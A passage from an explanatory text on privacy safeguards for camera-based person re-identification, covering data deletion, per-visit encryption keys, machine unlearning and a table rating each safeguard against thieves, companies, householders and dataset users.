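How hard it is to delete the data from a single visit depends on early design choices. A system that stores separate vectors, as Siv and colleagues' tracker does, can delete the ones from that visit. If a system keeps a running average instead, it can't remove one visit, so it has to discard the average and rebuild it from whatever other vectors remain.

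A company can encrypt the data from each visit with a separate key and destroy that key when the data expires, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. This doesn't affect a clip that the owner has already sent to a neighbour.

The surest way to remove the influence of a person's pictures from a trained network is to retrain it without them, which is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues describe a cheaper approach, machine unlearning, which adjusts the trained network to do worse on the pictures it should forget while staying accurate on the rest. The company then needs to test whether an attacker can still tell that the pictures were in the training set.

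### Which safeguard stops whom

A maker could also limit what the owner can do, for example by leaving out search by person and deleting vectors after each visit. That would make casual monitoring harder, but it would remove features that some customers pay for. It wouldn't stop a determined owner who can download the video and run other software on it. The only dependable technical safeguard against that owner is to keep the camera off, covered or pointed elsewhere.

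The table gives a judgement on each safeguard used alone, against four adversaries. The thief has a copy of the stored data. The company runs the service and can change its software. The householder owns the camera and knows the people in front of it. The dataset user has downloaded a research file.

| Safeguard | Thief | Company | Householder | Dataset user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces | Hides faces, but re-ID still works | Weak if the company does the blurring | Weak | Hides faces, but re-ID still works |
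| Noise-like pictures | Strong until the thief gets the network | None | None | Strong without the network |
| Event, silhouette or depth sensors | Partial | Partial | Hides details, but not routines | Partial |
| Identity directions removed | Partial, tested on faces | Partial if done before upload | Partial, as clothes may still match | None if pictures are included |
| Noise that meets the formula | Strong, but re-ID fails | Strong if the camera adds it before upload | None if the video remains | Strong for published totals |
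| Encrypted vectors | Strong without the key | Strong without the key | None | Strong without the key |
| Revocable vectors | Stops matches with new data only | None | None | Stops matches with other systems |
| Index exclusion and confusion loss | Partial, weaker for bags and clothes | Weak, as the company can replace the software | Partial, weaker for bags and clothes | None if pictures are included |
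| Processing on the device | Strong against a cloud breach, weak if the camera is stolen | Strong while the data stays there | None | Doesn't apply |
| Short retention | Limits the loss to recent records | Strong if the company complies | Strong unless the owner exports clips | Weak after download |
| New ID per visit, old vectors kept | Weak | None | Weak | Weak if vectors are included |
| New ID per visit, old vectors and pictures deleted | Leaves only times and places to link | Same, if the company complies | Weak, as the owner knows who comes when | Leaves only times and places to link |
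| Deletion of every copy | Strong against later theft | Strong if the company complies | Strong unless the owner has exported clips | None for files already downloaded |
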